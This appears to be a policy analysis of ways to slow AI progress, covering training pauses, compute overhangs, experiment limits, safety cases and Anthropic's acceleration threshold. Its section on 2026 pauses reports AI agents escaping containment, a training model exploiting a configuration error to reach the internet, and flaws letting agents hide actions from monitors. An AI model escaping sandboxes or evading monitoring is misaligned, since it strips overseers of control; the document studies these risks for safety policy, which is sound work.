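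Freezing the size of training runs would slow a takeoff more if many algorithmic improvements depend on scale. In Forethought's comparison with the LSTM, efficiency rose about 3.5-fold a year while training runs grew, but would have risen only 1.9-fold a year at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. If future improvements were similar, a freeze would also halve the pace of algorithmic progress. It would do less to slow gains from better data, which seem to depend less on scale.

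### What builds up during a pause

A pause stops training runs for a time, but research and chip production may continue. This creates a compute overhang, which is unused capacity for a sudden gain in capability. If all large runs stop for a year while algorithms improve 3-fold and available compute grows 5-fold, the next run can have 15 times the effective compute of the last one. Cunningham and his co-authors estimate that each e-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points on the ECI, so a 15-fold gain would add about 18 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

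Without the pause, companies would have made the same gain over several models, and people could have examined each one before the next arrived. The pause delays that gain and then brings it in one step. Afterwards, the frontier is back where it would have been, so the pause helps only if people use the year well and manage the restart carefully.

A common reply is that research without large runs slows down too, which leaves less of an overhang. The size of the jump depends on what continues during the year. The slower and faster rates of algorithmic progress here are illustrative:

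| During a one-year pause | Gain from algorithms | Gain in available compute | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and chip purchases continue as before | 3× | 5× | 15× |
| Research slows, but chip purchases continue | 1.5× | 5× | 7.5× |
| Research slows and companies stop adding chips | 1.5× | 1× | 1.5× |
| AI speeds up research despite the pause | 10× | 5× | 50× |

The reply is convincing for improvements that researchers can find or confirm only in large runs. It is also convincing if AI does much of the research, because the AI doing that research stops getting better without new models. Companies could still give existing models better tools or run more copies of them, but the feedback loop would be much weaker.

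The argument that a pause would slow a takeoff is less convincing if the pause covers only final training runs, since companies could continue their experiments. They could also move the idle chips to experiments, but this wouldn't speed up research much. If final runs take a tenth of a company's research compute, moving all of that to experiments would give them 11% more. By Greenblatt's formula, software would then improve only about 5% faster.

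Hardware growth would be hard to interrupt. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $71 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest runs to 2045. A company with such commitments would keep receiving chips during a one-year pause, whatever happened to its research.

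Governments could reduce the danger of a jump by limiting how much each new model gains after the restart. If each new model could have at most three times the effective compute of the last one that evaluators had examined, a 15-fold gain would take three models. Companies might need intermediate models in any case, because ideas that worked separately in small experiments often fail to work together in a large run. The rule would need a trusted measure of effective compute, though, and companies keep most of the necessary figures secret.

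### The pauses of 2026

Companies paused some of their training in 2026 after AI agents broke out of the environments meant to contain them. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date its largest planned run restarted. Anthropic described its own measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI began a broader pause in September.

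| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk practice environments for reinforcement learning, and external cybersecurity evaluations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | All other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools | 11 days |

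OpenAI began the September pause after a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* notes that OpenAI had released two more models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November. Anthropic also finished frontier models despite its pause. One of its unreleased models completed training in August–September and another in September–October, according to The Indian Express.

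These pauses were too short to change the overall pace much. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it grows about 8.5% in 11 days, which corresponds to roughly half a point on the ECI. An 11-day pause would create an equally small overhang.

They were more useful for security. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings, which let them move between systems and reach the internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed the problems and restarted training. It gave the rather limited assurance that the agents had found no way to reach the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding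 from its monitors.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

How long a pause needs to be depends on what people need to find out before it ends. Eleven days was enough to find and repair particular holes in a computer system, but it wouldn't be enough to learn whether a model hides its intentions, because researchers have no reliable test for that.

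### Limits on experiments and automated research

A limit on experiment compute would act earlier, by slowing the search for better methods. By Greenblatt's formula, if AI increased research labour tenfold, software would improve about 3.5 times as fast. If a regulator then cut experiment compute to a tenth, the pace would fall to about 1.26 times the original, almost cancelling the effect of the extra labour.

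The limit would be even more effective if labour were a poor substitute for compute. In the CES formula with a ρ of −0.5 and equal weights, the same cut would reduce the pace to a third of its original level, even with ten times the labour. However, a software-driven takeoff is unlikely in that case, because the shortage of compute would already hold it back. Such a takeoff is most likely if AI researchers can make progress with very few experiments, and a limit on experiments would then have the least effect.

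Limits on small experiments would be harder to enforce than limits on large runs. A small experiment can use the same chips that serve customers, and a regulator who sees only a company's total electricity use can't distinguish the two uses. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies don't systematically report how much compute they devote to experiments directed by AI, so a regulator also has no baseline.

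A rule could instead limit how much of the research AI does. If people had to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research could never run more than five times as fast as before, however good the AI became. But a fifth of the work is hard to define, because most of the acceleration at Anthropic comes from people working with AI, and a researcher who approves an agent's plan after a glance might count as having made the decision.

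Companies also have strong reasons not to accept such a limit alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing for its stock market listing that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

### Making a run conditional

A conditional rule would let a training run continue only while the developer could show that continuing was safe. OpenAI has proposed requiring safety cases before frontier runs continue. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and railways.

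A condition that applied only to release would come too late for some dangers. During reinforcement learning, models run code and use tools, and the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause happened during training. A safety case for training might therefore have to show that the model can't leave its environment, that monitors would detect an attempt, and that staff could shut the model down.

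Pausing a training run for checks needn't add much delay. A 90-day run at constant speed would use an eighth, a quarter and a half of its total compute by about days 11, 23 and 45. Stopping for three days of tests at each of these points would extend the run to 99 days, and the compute used in training would double from one check to the next. But three-day tests can't reveal a failure that takes a week to appear, and abilities gained in the final weeks would need a separate check at the end.

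The main difficulty is deciding who judges the safety case. OpenAI tested its own repairs in September and decided that they were good enough. A safety case could limit the pace only if someone with no stake in continuing the run could reject it, and if a rejection stopped the run.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a condition tied directly to the pace of progress. In an earlier version, Anthropic described the threshold as the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" and listed it separately from the ability to automate entry-level research.

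*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the version in force since July 2026 gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is two years' worth of progress in one year. This pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

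In the 2 November version of its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra wrote that, from her reading of METR's findings, Anthropic had already crossed it. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold by itself. The next day, according to Zinner, Anthropic amended the S-1 to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The last two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

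Expected progress is worth counting because an acceleration is hard to recognize early. Suppose the pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year on a capability index. The new trend would take almost five months to get 5.8 points ahead of the old one, which is how far a single model, Claude Mythos, stood above Anthropic's trend. Before then, an analyst could easily mistake a lasting acceleration for one unusually good model. Anthropic admits in the filing that it has previously recognized an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

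Meeting the threshold doesn't stop any training. Anthropic plans to record critical development activity, use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and systematically assess its models' alignment. It also wants to find more jailbreaks itself than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes (which pay outsiders for reporting flaws) combined. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone.

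Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were closer to a commitment to stop. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that, since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another company releases one first. Some critics there conclude that safety commitments by AI companies are worthless. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a supporter writing in a personal capacity replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions also warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. Both accounts imply that a company's voluntary threshold will be weakest when competition is most intense.

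The policy also requires risk reports, and METR's reviews of them give some idea of how well outside checks work. METR concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that there was very little risk from automated research. Besides the problems with its staff survey, the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion from the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields.

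METR's review of the August report similarly agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk. METR found it plausible that the models had crossed the acceleration threshold, but most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't. According to the broadcaster KSL, METR also said that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

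METR found real weaknesses both times, but it had no power to stop a run, and Anthropic controlled what it could publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review of the August report, was based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review, though it made no redactions. For a safety case to slow or stop training, reviewers would need to see the underlying evidence and be free to publish an unfavourable verdict.

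### The dispute over pacing

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models and to use the extra time wisely. His reasons, according to Observer, were the risks of loss of control, misuse and serious economic disruption. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination within the industry, and finally cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

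A slower pace could delay a dangerous capability by months. If the capability is 20 index points away, an industry moving at 30 points a year reaches it in 8 months, and one moving at 15 points a year reaches it in 16. The extra 8 months are far more than any of the 2026 pauses provided, and no training run would have to stop completely.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump opposed it. Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and Axios quotes his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Others object that a slowdown would delay the benefits of AI and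 let less careful developers catch up.

Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can act alone when it finds a fault in its own model. It doesn't address Amodei's concern about the pace, because a company that waits has no influence over rivals that keep going. Trump's objection depends on whether political leaders could recognise a danger and respond in time, which becomes harder as progress speeds up. The worry about less careful developers is more serious, especially if an agreement left some of them out.

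Critics can also point to Anthropic's own conduct, such as its release of two new models on 9 November. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), spending on short-term computing capacity moved the company from a quarterly profit to a loss. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its S-1 that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Yet Mowshowitz takes the same filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down by itself.

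This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because if one company slowed down alone, its rivals might soon take the lead, and the frontier would advance almost as fast as before. But every company can make this argument, so they could all favour a slowdown and still not slow down. An agreement would have to let each company check what the others were doing. As METR's heavily redacted assessment shows, even one company's pace is difficult for outsiders to verify, so independent evaluators are a sensible first step, provided they can report what they find.

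Companies would also need to agree on what to measure. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI published figures in November on how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using perplexity as a measure for pacing. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. Under the refitted scaling law, training Chinchilla with ten times the compute would reduce its perplexity from about 7.2 to 6.8, as would an algorithm with a compute multiplier of 10.

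Perplexity therefore avoids the main weakness of a fixed compute limit, because perplexity improves whether the gain comes from more compute or from better algorithms. Companies would have to test their models on the same unseen text and correct for different ways of splitting it into tokens. A larger problem is that pretraining perplexity doesn't reflect gains from later training. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so its perplexity may have been no better, although it was more capable. An agreement based on perplexity alone would leave companies free to scale up reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August.
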